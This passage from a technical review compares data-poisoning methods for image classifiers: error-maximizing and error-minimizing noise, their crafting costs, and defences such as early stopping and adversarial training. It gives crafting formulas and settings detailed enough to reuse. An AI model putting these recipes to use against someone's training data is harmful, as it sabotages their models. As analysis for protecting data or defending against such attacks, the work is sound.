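Their example of the effect of steps is the 100-step poison, which peaks at 45.02%, compared with 57.30% for the 250-step one. But they made the first with a ResNet-50 and the second with a ResNet-18, which confounds the comparison. The momentum attacks are a fairer test because all three used a ResNet-18. They peaked at 71.18% with 10 steps, 69.05% with 100 and 70.20% with 250, so the extra steps that lowered final accuracy barely changed peak accuracy.

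The attack that combines colour shifts, spatial distortions and per-pixel changes transfers as well as the 250-step attack, but it is a weak poison by either measure, with a peak accuracy of 80.31%. Noise can also poison well even when it is a weak attack. Random class-wise noise with a separate colour for each pixel fooled clean networks only about 12% of the time, but training on it still brought final accuracy down to 11.64%.

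Transfer is a better guide to peak accuracy within a single type of attack. Among the six error-maximizing poisons that only add per-pixel noise within the 8/255 budget, the order by transfer almost matches the order by peak. At one end, the ten-step attack fooled networks 17% of the time and had a peak of 83.43%. The 100-step attack fooled them 80% of the time and had the lowest peak of the six. Only the 250-step attack breaks the pattern. Six poisons are too few for a firm conclusion, but the data do not suggest that transfer is irrelevant for ordinary PGD poisons.

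### Finding the peak without a clean test set

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping an essentially passive defence. A practitioner who suspects nothing would still choose the model with the best validation accuracy, and they say this requires no new data. But they measured peak accuracy on clean test images, and a victim who has scraped only poisoned images would have to set some of those aside for validation.

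Routine early stopping picks the wrong model when the validation set is poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a ResNet-18 on images with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and got 99.99% accuracy on poisoned validation images and 10.02% on clean ones. The victim would see only the first score and have no reason to go back to an earlier epoch.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, tested early stopping directly, but only on their own variant of error-minimizing noise and with an adversarially trained victim. Without early stopping, the victim reached 31.92% accuracy. For early stopping, they held out a tenth of the data for validation and tried four settings for how long to wait for an improvement before stopping. When the whole validation set was poisoned, accuracy rose by about four points with one setting and fell slightly with the other three. When half of the validation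 set was clean, accuracy was 57.48% with three settings and 47.22% with the other.

The benefit did not grow steadily with the share of clean images. At 30% clean there was no gain, and at 70% one setting still ended at 31.89%. Every large gain in the experiment ended at either 57.48% or 47.22%, so early stopping was probably choosing among the same few saved models across settings. The experiment shows that clean validation images can help, but the results are too uneven to show how many a victim needs.

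Telling a good epoch from a ruined one takes few clean labelled images. With 100, the standard error on an accuracy of 57% is about five points, so it is easy to distinguish from 8%. A victim with many more clean images has better options than early stopping. In the autoregressive paper's tests, a ResNet-18 trained on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and no poisoned data reached 74.97%, which is higher than any peak above for the 250-step poison or for error-minimizing noise. Early stopping is therefore most useful to someone who has enough clean images to compare saved models but too few to train on.

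Clean images can also recover useful features that a poisoned network has learned but does not use well. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that 5,000 clean images could bring a ViT trained on poisoned data to nearly 69% accuracy, compared with 37.40% for a randomly initialized ViT given the same images. Across architectures, useful features were easiest to recover from networks trained on the error-maximizing poison. This agrees with that poison's high peak accuracy, since both results suggest that networks trained on it learn more from the images themselves.

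Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tried to detect when test accuracy starts to fall without using any clean images. In their example, a ResNet-18's training and test accuracy both rose for the first three epochs, then training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy fell. They monitor the network's internal activations on 1,000 poisoned training images and treat unusually early separation of the classes into tight clusters as a sign that the network has started to rely on the noise. When this happens, they return to the model saved one epoch earlier and lower the learning rate, starting with the layers nearest the input.

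Because training continues after each return, the result can exceed the ordinary peak. Without extra augmentation, a ResNet-18 reached 82.48% on the error-maximizing poison and 58.63% on error-minimizing noise. That gap is specific to the architecture, so it does not establish that error-maximizing poisons are generally easier to escape. On four of the six networks that Dang and colleagues tested, accuracy was higher with error-minimizing noise, and the averages were close, at 65.56% for the error-maximizing poison and 63.43% for error-minimizing noise. The method also lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy when it was trained on clean CIFAR-10, from 92.41% to 82.43%.

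## Crafting cost and dependence on the crafting model

A poisoner needs compute, suitable data and a crafting model to make the noise. Published compute figures are hard to compare because Fowl and colleagues report hours on particular graphics cards, while Huang and colleagues report a share of an ordinary training run. The table shows the figures for CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Hardware | Error-maximizing | Error-minimizing |
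|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | four RTX 2080 Ti | about 6 hours | not timed |
| Huang and colleagues | not stated | not timed | 60% of a training run (sample-wise), 10% (class-wise) |
| Zhu, Yu and Gao | one RTX 3090 | not timed | about 90 minutes (sample-wise), 15 minutes (class-wise) |
| Fu and colleagues | one V100 | 0.5 hours | 0.4 hours |

The six hours that Fowl and colleagues report include training the crafting model. They say a poisoner can cut the time roughly eightfold by starting from a pretrained model and using only one restart. A restart repeats the whole search from a new random starting point. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) says the standard recipe runs the 250 steps eight times.

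Huang and colleagues describe the computation needed to craft their noise as "far less than training a model" on the data. That is fair for class-wise noise but generous for sample-wise noise, which takes 60% as much computation as training and six times as much as class-wise noise. Zhu, Yu and Gao found the same ratio between the two.

### Counting passes over the data

One PGD step on every image takes one forward and backward pass over the training set, about as much computation as one training epoch. The computation for both methods can therefore be measured in passes over the data. Neither original paper reports the number of passes, so the totals below are estimates from the published settings.

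| Recipe for CIFAR-10 | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing, eight restarts | 40 epochs + 8 × 250 steps | 2,040 |
| Error-maximizing, one restart | 40 epochs + 250 steps | 290 |
| Error-maximizing, one restart, pretrained model | 250 steps | 250 |
| Error-minimizing, one round of the original loop | 20 steps | about 20 |
| Error-minimizing, from the reported 60% | 0.6 × 60 epochs | 36 |

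Going from the first recipe to the third cuts the work by a factor of 8.2, which agrees with Fowl and colleagues' "roughly 8".

The total computation for error-minimizing noise depends on how many rounds the loop needs, which Huang and colleagues do not report. The 20 PGD steps account for almost all the computation in a round, since the ten training batches are only a small fraction of an epoch. The 36 passes they report would cover fewer than two such rounds.

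The loop could finish in so few rounds because it measures the error rate on the same model it has just fitted the noise to, and 20 steps may be enough to bring a barely trained network below 1% error. But the timing by Zhu, Yu and Gao suggests more rounds. Fowl and colleagues' six hours is about 42 seconds per pass on a single RTX 2080 Ti. At that speed, Zhu, Yu and Gao's 90 minutes would cover about 130 passes, or six rounds, and they used a faster card. Chen and colleagues list ten "attack iterations" in their settings for error-minimizing noise. If these are rounds, the noise took 200 passes, but each round also has ten training batches, so the setting may refer to those instead.

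Fu and colleagues are the only group in the table to time both families, and they report almost the same time for each, 0.4 hours for error-minimizing noise and 0.5 hours for the error-maximizing poison. These times may not cover the same work. For error-minimizing noise, they trained the crafting model for 5,000 iterations on batches of 128 images, with ten noise steps before each weight update. That comes to about 141 passes over the data, at ten seconds per pass. At the same speed, the 250-step error-maximizing attack alone would take 0.7 hours, which is longer than the 0.5 hours they report.

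The mismatch is larger on their ImageNet subset, where about 24 passes took 3.9 hours for error-minimizing noise. At that rate, a 100-step error-maximizing attack should take about 16 hours, but they report 5.2. They describe the reported times as the time taken to train the noise generators, which for the error-maximizing poison may mean training the clean model without running the attack.

Error-minimizing noise therefore probably takes less compute to craft than a full 250-step attack, though nobody has shown how much less. The difference shrinks if the poisoner only wants to match the damage that error-minimizing noise does by the end of training, because Fowl and colleagues' 50-step attack already does more. With one restart, that attack would take about 90 passes, or 50 with a pretrained model, assuming the other seven restarts add little. Fowl and colleagues do not report how much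 they add.

Some later methods take much longer. The robust version of error-minimizing noise, designed to withstand adversarial training, took Fu and colleagues 22.6 hours to craft on CIFAR-10. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports nearly the same time for this noise and 36 minutes for hypocritical perturbations. A poison that Zhu, Miao and colleagues proposed in 2026 takes about 3.6 hours on an A800. Other methods are much faster. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* sharply reduces computing time by using only linear crafting models, and Zhu, Yu and Gao made random class-wise noise in about three seconds without a crafting model.

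### Data requirements

An error-maximizing poisoner who has a model trained on clean data can perturb each image separately. Fowl and colleagues processed ImageNet in batches of 25,000 to save memory, which did not change the perturbations. A poisoner could also divide the images among many machines, or perturb photographs one at a time as people upload them.

Fowl and colleagues argue that error-minimizing noise lacks this flexibility because its joint optimization needs the entire training set at once, whereas social media companies acquire their data gradually. The objection is fair for Huang and colleagues' sample-wise algorithm, which builds up each image's noise while training the crafting model. The algorithm has no separate step for making noise for a photograph that arrives after this optimization ends.

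Huang and colleagues needed only a fifth of the training set to make class-wise noise, so a company could add the same ten patterns to new pictures with almost no extra work. Huang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that class-wise noise is easier to expose than sample-wise noise.

Class-wise noise transferred from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 reduced the final accuracy of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to around 10%. The classes were paired by visual similarity, and some of the matches were loose, such as zebra noise on horses and ox noise on deer. With class-wise noise made on CIFAR-10 itself, the same three networks ended between 13% and 17%, so using another dataset did not weaken the final effect.

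The face experiment is closer to what an ordinary user could do. Huang and colleagues made the noise with CelebA photographs, and it still protected people in WebFace, so the poisoner did not need the rest of the victim's dataset. The poisoner in the ship experiment, which used sample-wise noise, did not need it either. However, Huang and colleagues had all the ship pictures when they made the noise, so this experiment does not test images that arrive later.

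Fu and colleagues' version of sample-wise noise could in principle handle images added later. They compute the final noise from a finished crafting model, so at that stage each image's noise is as independent of the other images as it is in the error-maximizing method. Fowl and colleagues' objection therefore applies to only one algorithm for making error-minimizing noise.

The error-maximizing method needs a large set of clean labelled images to train the clean model, which Fowl and colleagues list as a limitation. They also trained their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on the same images they later perturbed. They suggest that a model trained on a different dataset might work, since adversarial examples often transfer between datasets, but they do not test this. For a poisoner with little data, the ImageNet and CelebA experiments are better evidence than what Fowl and colleagues offer for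 their own method.

### Changing the crafting architecture

Fowl and colleagues repeated their untargeted attack with five crafting architectures and trained five victims on each poison. The table gives the victims' clean test accuracy in percent. ConvNet is a plain convolutional network.

| Crafting model | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
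| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 | 7.5 |
| ConvNet | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 | 11.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 | 14.9 |
| VGG19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 | 20.5 |

Every crafting model produced a strong poison. Even the poison crafted with VGG19 reduced the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to 18.53%, just below the 19.85% for error-minimizing noise in the same paper. The choice of crafting model still matters, because average victim accuracy was nearly three times as high with VGG19 as with ResNet-18.

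Crafting the poison on the victim's own architecture does not seem to help. A VGG19 victim reached 20.88% accuracy on the poison crafted with VGG19, but only 10.98% on the one crafted with ResNet-18. MobileNetV2 likewise reached 9.60% on its own poison and 6.11% on the ResNet-18 poison. A larger crafting model brings no clear benefit either, since the ResNet-50 poison was less effective than the ResNet-18 poison on every victim and about as effective as the one crafted with the plain ConvNet.

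Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Untargeted poisons vary with their starting point, and even the more stable class-targeted result changed by about a point when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reran it. The gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNet is therefore too small to interpret, but the weakness of the VGG19 poison on all five victims is probably real.

Neither of the main papers on error-minimizing noise includes an equivalent test. Huang and colleagues always made their noise with a ResNet-18, and so did Fu and colleagues. Their experiments on other architectures change only the victim model. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' sample-wise noise worked about as well on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 as on a ResNet-18, but less well on a VGG-11, which reached 29.00% test accuracy. These results show that noise made with a ResNet-18 carries over to other networks, but not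 how well noise made with a VGG or a MobileNet would work.

Huang and colleagues varied the crafting run by making two sets of class-wise noise with the same method and giving each image one of the two at random, as might happen if people protected their pictures separately. The victim's accuracy rose from 16.42% with a single set to 25.41% with the mixture. The noise still worked, but it was weaker when the images of a class no longer shared one pattern. Users who craft their noise independently will therefore probably get a weaker effect than the main reported results.

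### An adversarially trained crafting model

How a poisoner trains the crafting model can matter much more than its architecture. Fowl and colleagues also made a poison with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, meaning one trained on images that an attack perturbs anew in every batch. A ResNet-18 victim trained on this poison reached 81.79% clean test accuracy, and the other four victims reached 77.70% to 85.58%.

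Fowl and colleagues attribute the failure to the features that an adversarially trained network uses. An ordinary network relies partly on patterns that tiny changes can reverse, so a small perturbation can insert strong evidence for the wrong class. Adversarial training makes the network rely on patterns that are harder to change, and a perturbation limited to 8/255 can do little to alter them. A poisoner who downloads a pretrained model therefore needs to know how it was trained.

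Error-minimizing noise appears less fragile in this respect. Fu and colleagues make their robust version by also training the crafting model on perturbed images. The perturbation can change each pixel value by at most a chosen amount, called the radius. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with a noise budget of 8/255.

| Radius used when training the crafting model | Clean test accuracy (%) |
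|---|---|
| ordinary error-minimizing noise | 13.20 |
| 1/255 | 13.05 |
| 2/255 | 20.60 |
| 3/255 | 20.67 |
| 4/255 | 27.09 |

The noise weakens as the radius grows, but even at 4/255 it does far more damage than the error-maximizing poison from an adversarially trained model. When Fu and colleagues doubled both limits, to a radius of 8/255 and a noise budget of 16/255, the victim's accuracy was 24.08%.

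However, this is not a matched test. Fu and colleagues train the crafting model and the noise together, optimizing the noise to keep the loss low even after a further perturbation, while Fowl and colleagues run an ordinary attack on an already trained model. Fu and colleagues also keep the radius below the noise budget because, at an equal radius, the further perturbation could cancel the noise. Fowl and colleagues do not state the radius for their crafting model. The two results show that error-minimizing noise can work with an adversarially trained crafting model, but they do not show which of these differences makes it work.

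### Several checkpoints instead of one finished model

Chen and colleagues changed the crafting model in another way. Their method, self-ensemble protection, trains one ResNet-18 on clean images for 120 epochs and saves checkpoints along the way. It then searches for perturbations that make all the checkpoints predict the wrong class. They reason that a victim model passes through many states during training, so noise that fools only a finished network may have little effect earlier in training.

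The basic version is the class-targeted attack with the gradients summed over the checkpoints:

x′ ← clip( x′ − α · sign( Σₖ ∇L(fₖ(x′), g(y)) ) )

Here fₖ is the k-th checkpoint, g(y) is the target class as before, and the gradient is with respect to x′. Summing helps only if the checkpoints give different information. Chen and colleagues compared the checkpoints' gradients on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found them close to orthogonal. Gradients from checkpoints of one run differed about as much as those from separately trained networks with different architectures.

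They then added two refinements. Feature alignment replaces cross-entropy with the distance between the image's last-layer features and the average features of the target class. Variance reduction takes trial steps with randomly chosen checkpoints before each real step, which makes the combined gradient less dependent on any one checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with a budget of only 2/255 and kept computation roughly equal. They ran Fowl and colleagues' attack with four restarts, for a total of 1,000 steps, and built a conventional ensemble of 30 separately trained networks. In the table, one attack pass is one gradient computation per image on one network.

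| Method | Training epochs | Attack passes | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | Average of five victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues' attack | 40 | 1,000 | 41.35 | 45.1 |
| Checkpoints only | 120 | 900 | 19.92 | 21.3 |
| Checkpoints with feature alignment | 120 | 900 | 16.91 | 19.8 |
| Checkpoints with both refinements | 120 | 900 | 14.68 | 17.5 |
| 30 separate networks | 3,600 | 900 | 16.32 | 19.9 |

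Using checkpoints cut the victims' accuracy by more than half and took almost the same amount of computation as the single-model attack. The 30 separate networks worked only slightly better than plain checkpoints, although they took 30 times as much training. Chen and colleagues varied the number of checkpoints from 3 to 120 and found that the benefit levelled off at around 30.

They conclude that information from several models helps much more than extra attack steps. Part of the gain may come from how the comparison was set up, however. The baseline splits its 1,000 steps into four separate searches of 250, and repeating a search may be a poor use of the extra computation. Its crafting model was also trained for 40 epochs instead of 120. But changing both would have to improve the single model's result by more than 20 points for it to catch up, which seems unlikely.

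At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the full method reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 4.73%, compared with the published 6.25% for the single-model attack. The single-model attack leaves little room for improvement at that limit, so the choice of crafting models matters more when the noise has to be very faint.

Self-ensemble protection also narrows one of the original differences between the two families by using several states of its crafting model. Error-minimizing noise already does this, because the noise carries over from one round to the next while the model trains. But those states come from training on noisy images, and each update uses only the current one. Chen and colleagues take their checkpoints from clean training, starting at epoch 8 in the full method, and use them together in every update. They did not test early and late checkpoints separately, so it is unclear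 whether the early ones add anything beyond variety.

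## Adversarial training at increasing radius

Nearly all the victims so far trained on the poisoned images without modifying them. A victim can instead use adversarial training, which uses PGD to compute a new perturbation for each batch that raises the current network's loss. At a perturbation radius of 0, this is ordinary training.

### Why it should undo both families

If a poisoner stays within 8/255, every clean image lies within 8/255 of its poisoned copy. A network whose loss is low everywhere within that distance of the poisoned image must also have a low loss on the clean one, whichever objective the poisoner used. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turn this into a bound. For any classifier f and any radius r at least as large as the poisoner's budget ε,

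average of L(f(x), y) over clean images ≤ average over poisoned images of [ the maximum over d, |d| ≤ r, of L(f(x + δ + d), y) ].

The proof relies on the change d = −δ, which is within the radius and restores the clean image, so the maximum loss cannot be lower than the clean loss.

The bound assumes that the labels are correct and that victim and poisoner measure the size of a change the same way. It also compares averages over whole distributions, so a victim with a finite training set still needs the model to generalize. The bound helps only if its right-hand side, the adversarial loss, is small. A poison can still work if the victim chooses a radius below the budget, where the bound does not apply, or if the poison keeps the adversarial loss high.

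Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the poison budget and training radius both set to 8/255. A class-targeted error-maximizing poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.70% under ordinary training. Adversarial training restored it to 84.18%, compared with 85.18% for adversarial training on clean images. With hypocritical perturbations, which reinforce the correct label, adversarial training raised accuracy from 61.35% to 86.74%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, reaching 17.32% on the error-maximizing poison and 63.36% on the hypocritical one, so the defence needs to search for worst-case perturbations.

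They also analyse a toy problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature has mean y, and d weak features each have mean ηy, with η small. The poisoner can shift each weak feature by 2η, either toward the wrong class, giving it mean −ηy, or toward the right one, giving it mean 3ηy. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean in the training data. The best linear classifier under adversarial training first shrinks each mean toward zero by the radius. With η = 0.01, 10,000 weak features and noise of standard deviation 1, the model gives these accuracies on clean data:

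| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training, radius 2η (%) |
|---|---|---|
| weak features shifted toward the wrong class | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| weak features shifted toward the right class | 89.7 | 92.1 |

The best classifier trained on clean data also reaches 92.1%. Adversarial training discards the reversed features and shrinks the exaggerated ones to their natural size.

The same calculation suggests that a radius of η, half the budget, is enough to remove the reversed features, which have size η. Removing the exaggerated features takes the full 2η. A poison that reinforces the correct label should therefore keep working at larger radii than one that points to a wrong class. However, the toy problem does not explain how much damage error-minimizing noise does, since the reinforcing shift lowers accuracy by only about two points here.

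### The sweep at a budget of 8/255

Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five radii. They reimplemented both poisoning methods, using the class-targeted version of the error-maximizing one. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

| Training radius | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 |
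| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 |

Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the poison budget, almost completely undoes the error-maximizing poison. With error-minimizing noise, the victim still reaches only 22.08% accuracy at that radius, and the noise lowers accuracy by 21 points at 2/255. By 4/255, accuracy under both poisons is within two points of clean training, although the bound gives no guarantee below 8/255.

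Doubling the poison budget to 16/255 widens the gap between the two families. A victim adversarially trained at a radius of 8/255 reaches 64.71% accuracy when trained on images with error-minimizing noise and 82.56% with the error-maximizing poison, compared with 84.79% on clean images. This order agrees with the toy calculation, but Fu and colleagues' error-maximizing poison was unusually weak to begin with, and a faithful reproduction might remain effective at a slightly larger radius.

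On the other two datasets, neither poison is effective even at the smallest radius. At 1/255 on CIFAR-100, the victim model reaches 71.47% accuracy with the error-minimizing poison and 70.03% with the error-maximizing poison, compared with 71.90% on clean images. On the ImageNet subset, the accuracies are 74.88%, 75.14% and 76.20%, in the same order.

Fu and colleagues use the training loss to explain why error-minimizing noise fails. The noise keeps the loss low in ordinary training, but the perturbations the victim adds in adversarial training raise it again. As their radius grows, the loss curve on noisy images eventually coincides with the one on clean images, so the loss pushes the network to learn from the images as strongly as it would without the noise.

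Liu and colleagues found an exception in a small face dataset with 1,020 training photographs of ten people. With adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, a network trained on clean photographs recognized 50.56% of the test images, compared with 36.39% after the error-maximizing poison and 19.72% after error-minimizing noise. The test set has only 180 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but both poisons still lowered accuracy substantially. The recovery on CIFAR-10 may depend on having thousands of images per class.

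### Robust error-minimizing noise

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to optimize the noise against a victim who trains adversarially. Their objective adds a maximization inside the min-min problem:

minimize over θ: the average over training images of [ the minimum over δᵢ of E over t of the maximum over dᵢ of L(f(t(xᵢ + δᵢ) + dᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ].

δᵢ is the released noise, limited to 8/255, and dᵢ is the simulated victim's attack, limited to a smaller radius such as 4/255. The function t is a random crop and flip, and E averages over these transformations. The crafting model is a ResNet-18 with random starting weights.

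1. Take a batch of images and start new noise for them.
2. Draw five random transformations of the noisy images. For each, run a ten-step attack that raises the loss.
3. Average the five gradients with respect to the noise, take one step that lowers the loss, and clip the noise to its budget. Do this and the previous step ten times in all.
4. Draw one more transformation, attack the result, and update the model's weights on the attacked images.
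5. After 5,000 batches, freeze the model and compute the final noise for every image in the same way.

The noise takes longer to generate because of the nesting. Each batch takes 10 × 5 × 11 gradient computations for the noise and another 11 for the weight update, or 561 in total. Ordinary error-minimizing noise needs 11 in the same code, so the difference is a factor of 51, close to the reported increase from 0.4 to 22.6 hours.

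Against a victim at radius 4/255, the noise reduced accuracy to 48.16%, and two partial versions show that both additions are necessary.

| Inner attack while crafting | Averaging over transformations | Victim's accuracy at radius 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 88.62 |
| no | yes | 89.15 |
| yes | no | 89.41 |
| yes | yes | 48.16 |

Averaging makes error-minimizing noise more effective at smaller radii, even without the inner attack. At radius 1/255, it reduced the victim's accuracy from 71.47% to 9.45% on CIFAR-100 and from 74.88% to 12.80% on the ImageNet subset. The early failure of error-minimizing noise on these datasets was therefore due more to how the noise was crafted than to error minimization itself. The error-maximizing attack failed on them even though it already used differentiable augmentation during crafting.

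### Which part of the procedure makes the noise robust

Fu and colleagues attacked the images both when they updated the crafting model and when they updated the noise. Liu and colleagues separated the two attacks and compared procedures on CIFAR-10, again with a victim adversarially trained at radius 4/255. A procedure that needs much less computation worked better.

| Crafting model trained on attacked images | Change added while optimizing the noise | Hours | Victim's accuracy (%) |
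|---|---|---|---|
| yes | worst-case attack | 22 | 46.72 |
| no | worst-case attack | 15 | 88.28 |
| yes | none | 6 | 37.90 |
| yes | random | 6 | 30.26 |

The noise is useless unless the crafting model is adversarially trained. Attacking the images during the noise step takes most of the time and makes the poison worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noise overfits to one kind of attack, so they replace the attack with random changes and call the result stable error-minimizing noise.

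A correlation analysis supports this, as greater robustness in the crafting model is correlated with stronger protection. This evidence is weaker than the ablation because the models are checkpoints from a crafting run, and much besides robustness changes during training.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, simplify the noise step further. They optimize the noise on the ordinary loss, with no attack and no averaging, and train the crafting model adversarially on the noisy images. They also add a penalty to the model's loss:

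(1/K) Σₖ (fₖ(x) − 1/K)²,

where K is the number of classes and fₖ(x) is the probability of class k for the clean image x. The penalty pushes the crafting model toward random guessing on clean images, which is the outcome the poisoner wants from the victim.

The next table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10, with all poisons crafted for a victim that trains at radius 4/255. A poisoner releases the images once, so each column keeps the crafting radius fixed while the victim's radius changes.

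| Victim's radius | Robust noise (Fu and colleagues) | Stable noise (Liu and colleagues) | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.09 | 10.52 | 12.71 |
| 1/255 | 28.21 | 12.16 | 14.71 |
| 2/255 | 30.69 | 21.68 | 15.38 |
| 3/255 | 35.80 | 23.43 | 15.51 |
| 4/255 | 48.16 | 31.92 | 23.12 |

Fang and colleagues argue that their method works because Fu and colleagues' crafting model is not robust. This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which updates that model on attacked images, or with Liu and colleagues' finding that the noise works because of this update. Apart from the penalty and the missing transformations, Fang and colleagues' procedure is close to the 37.90% variant in Liu and colleagues' ablation.

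Guessing the victim's radius correctly can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues tested stable noise against a victim training at 4/255. The victim reached 67.52% accuracy when the noise was crafted with a random radius of 1/255, 35.63% with 2/255, and 62.09% with 3/255. They describe the effect of a mismatch as slight, which does not fit these numbers. The jump at 3/255 suggests that results vary considerably between crafting runs.

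The noise's effect also depends on the model architectures. With noise from a ResNet-18 and a radius of 4/255, a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% accuracy when trained on images with robust noise, 77.85% with stable noise and 72.42% with Fang and colleagues' noise, compared with 83.27% on clean images. Fang and colleagues also varied the crafting model. Their noise reduced average accuracy across five victim models to 34.26% when made with a ResNet-18 and to 64.33% when made with a VGG-16. Ordinary error-minimizing noise left average accuracy between 85% and 89% with all four crafting architectures, so changing the crafting architecture does not make the original method effective.

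Liu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both reprint Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures for the two original poisons, identical to the second decimal. These later papers therefore do not independently confirm the radius sweep.

### Why a robust crafting model helps only one family

Adversarially training the crafting model makes error-minimizing noise robust, but it ruined Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing poison, and a normally trained victim model still reached 81.79% accuracy. The two methods probably rely on different properties of the crafting model.

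An error-maximizing attack has to add features of a wrong class that a fully trained model already recognizes. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* describes the resulting images as containing useful features with the wrong label. A robust model recognizes few such features that fit within a perturbation of 8/255.

The model used to craft error-minimizing noise trains on the noisy images while the noise is being made, so it can learn to respond to whatever pattern the noise contains. The noise therefore does not need to contain features of any real class. Adversarial training then favours patterns that survive an attack of 4/255, and noise of up to 8/255 is large enough to include them.

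*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) gives some support to both halves of this explanation. The poisoner had a budget of 32/255, much larger than the 8/255 radius at which the victim was trained. Even with that budget, a class-targeted poison crafted with a frozen, ordinarily trained model had almost no effect. One crafted with a frozen robust model lowered the victim's accuracy on attacked test images from about 50% to about 30%. So a robust model can guide an error-maximizing poison if the budget is large enough to change robust features. Every image of a class also had to share the same target class. Random, least likely and most easily confused targets all failed.

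Wang and colleagues then replaced the frozen model with one that starts from random weights. They alternately move each image toward its target class and adversarially train the model to predict that class, stopping when the model predicts the target for 99% of the poisoned images. The victim's accuracy on attacked test images fell from 31.4% to 0.6%. Its accuracy on clean test images was 56.52%, compared with 85.14% after adversarial training on clean data.

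The choice of target labels makes no difference in the new procedure, although inducing noise is presented as a targeted attack. Every image of class y gets the label g(y), where g maps the classes one to one. A model with random weights has not yet learned any features for g(y), so training it on g(y) is the same as training it on y with its outputs renamed. After renaming, each noise step lowers the loss on the correct label. Inducing noise is therefore error-minimizing noise with an adversarially trained crafting model, and its success does not show that error-maximizing poisons can be made robust in the same way.

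The poison's resistance to adversarial training also has limits. A victim trained at radius 4/255, an eighth of the poison's budget, reached only 22.16% clean accuracy, but one trained at 16/255, half the budget, reached 67.36%, against 67.94% without poison. Fu and colleagues' robust noise was more resistant relative to its budget of 16/255, limiting a victim trained at half that radius to 36.37%.

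### Poisons that blur the classes

The methods above rely on a radius smaller than the budget. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) target the case that the bound covers, where the radius is at least the budget. They try to give images of different classes the same features, so that even a robust network has trouble separating them. This is compatible with the bound, which allows a high clean loss when the adversarial loss stays high.

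Li and colleagues' method, feature entanglement, uses a frozen robust network to measure features. One version pushes each image away from the average features of its own class, and the other pulls it toward the average of the nearest other class. The method resembles error-maximizing poisons more than error-minimizing noise, both in using an already trained model and in the direction it changes images.

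Fang and colleagues found almost no effect when they tested the attack by Wen and colleagues. The victim model reached 94.65% accuracy under ordinary training and 89.52% at a radius of 4/255, matching its accuracy with clean images to within 0.01 points. However, they kept the radius at or below half the budget, so they did not test the setting that Wen and colleagues designed the attack for. The weak result under ordinary training is less surprising given that Wen and colleagues propose a separate hybrid attack to poison ordinary and adversarially trained models at once.

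Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, also try to make the classes overlap, by raising the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. It equals the average of 1 − maxₖ p(k | x), where p(k | x) is the probability of class k given image x. They estimate these probabilities from the labels of nearby images in a ResNet-18's feature space, then change the images by gradient steps to raise the estimated Bayes error. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

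"Provably" in the title refers to the estimate, which the paper's theorem guarantees will not fall if the step size is small enough. The theorem does not show that the images themselves became ambiguous, and a person can still label them. The victim model reached 28.12% accuracy under ordinary training, so the poison is weaker in that setting than most versions of the two original poisons. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5%.

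Zhang and colleagues call this a drop of 21.5 points, but their baseline is ordinary training on clean images, and they give no radius for the test. Against Fu and colleagues' adversarially trained baselines, the drop would be about 10 points if the radius was 8/255, or 15 if it was 4/255. That is still a larger drop than either original poison causes at 4/255.

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared earlier poisons on CIFAR-10 with their own, which they derived from an analysis of mutual information. Their poison gave the lowest accuracy under adversarial training at radii of 2/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and matched stable error-minimizing noise at 4/255.

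### What the defence costs

Adversarial training lowers accuracy even when the data isn't poisoned. Fu and colleagues' results on clean images, in percent, show how quickly accuracy falls as the radius grows.

| Training radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 76.27 | 80.66 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 71.90 | 76.20 |
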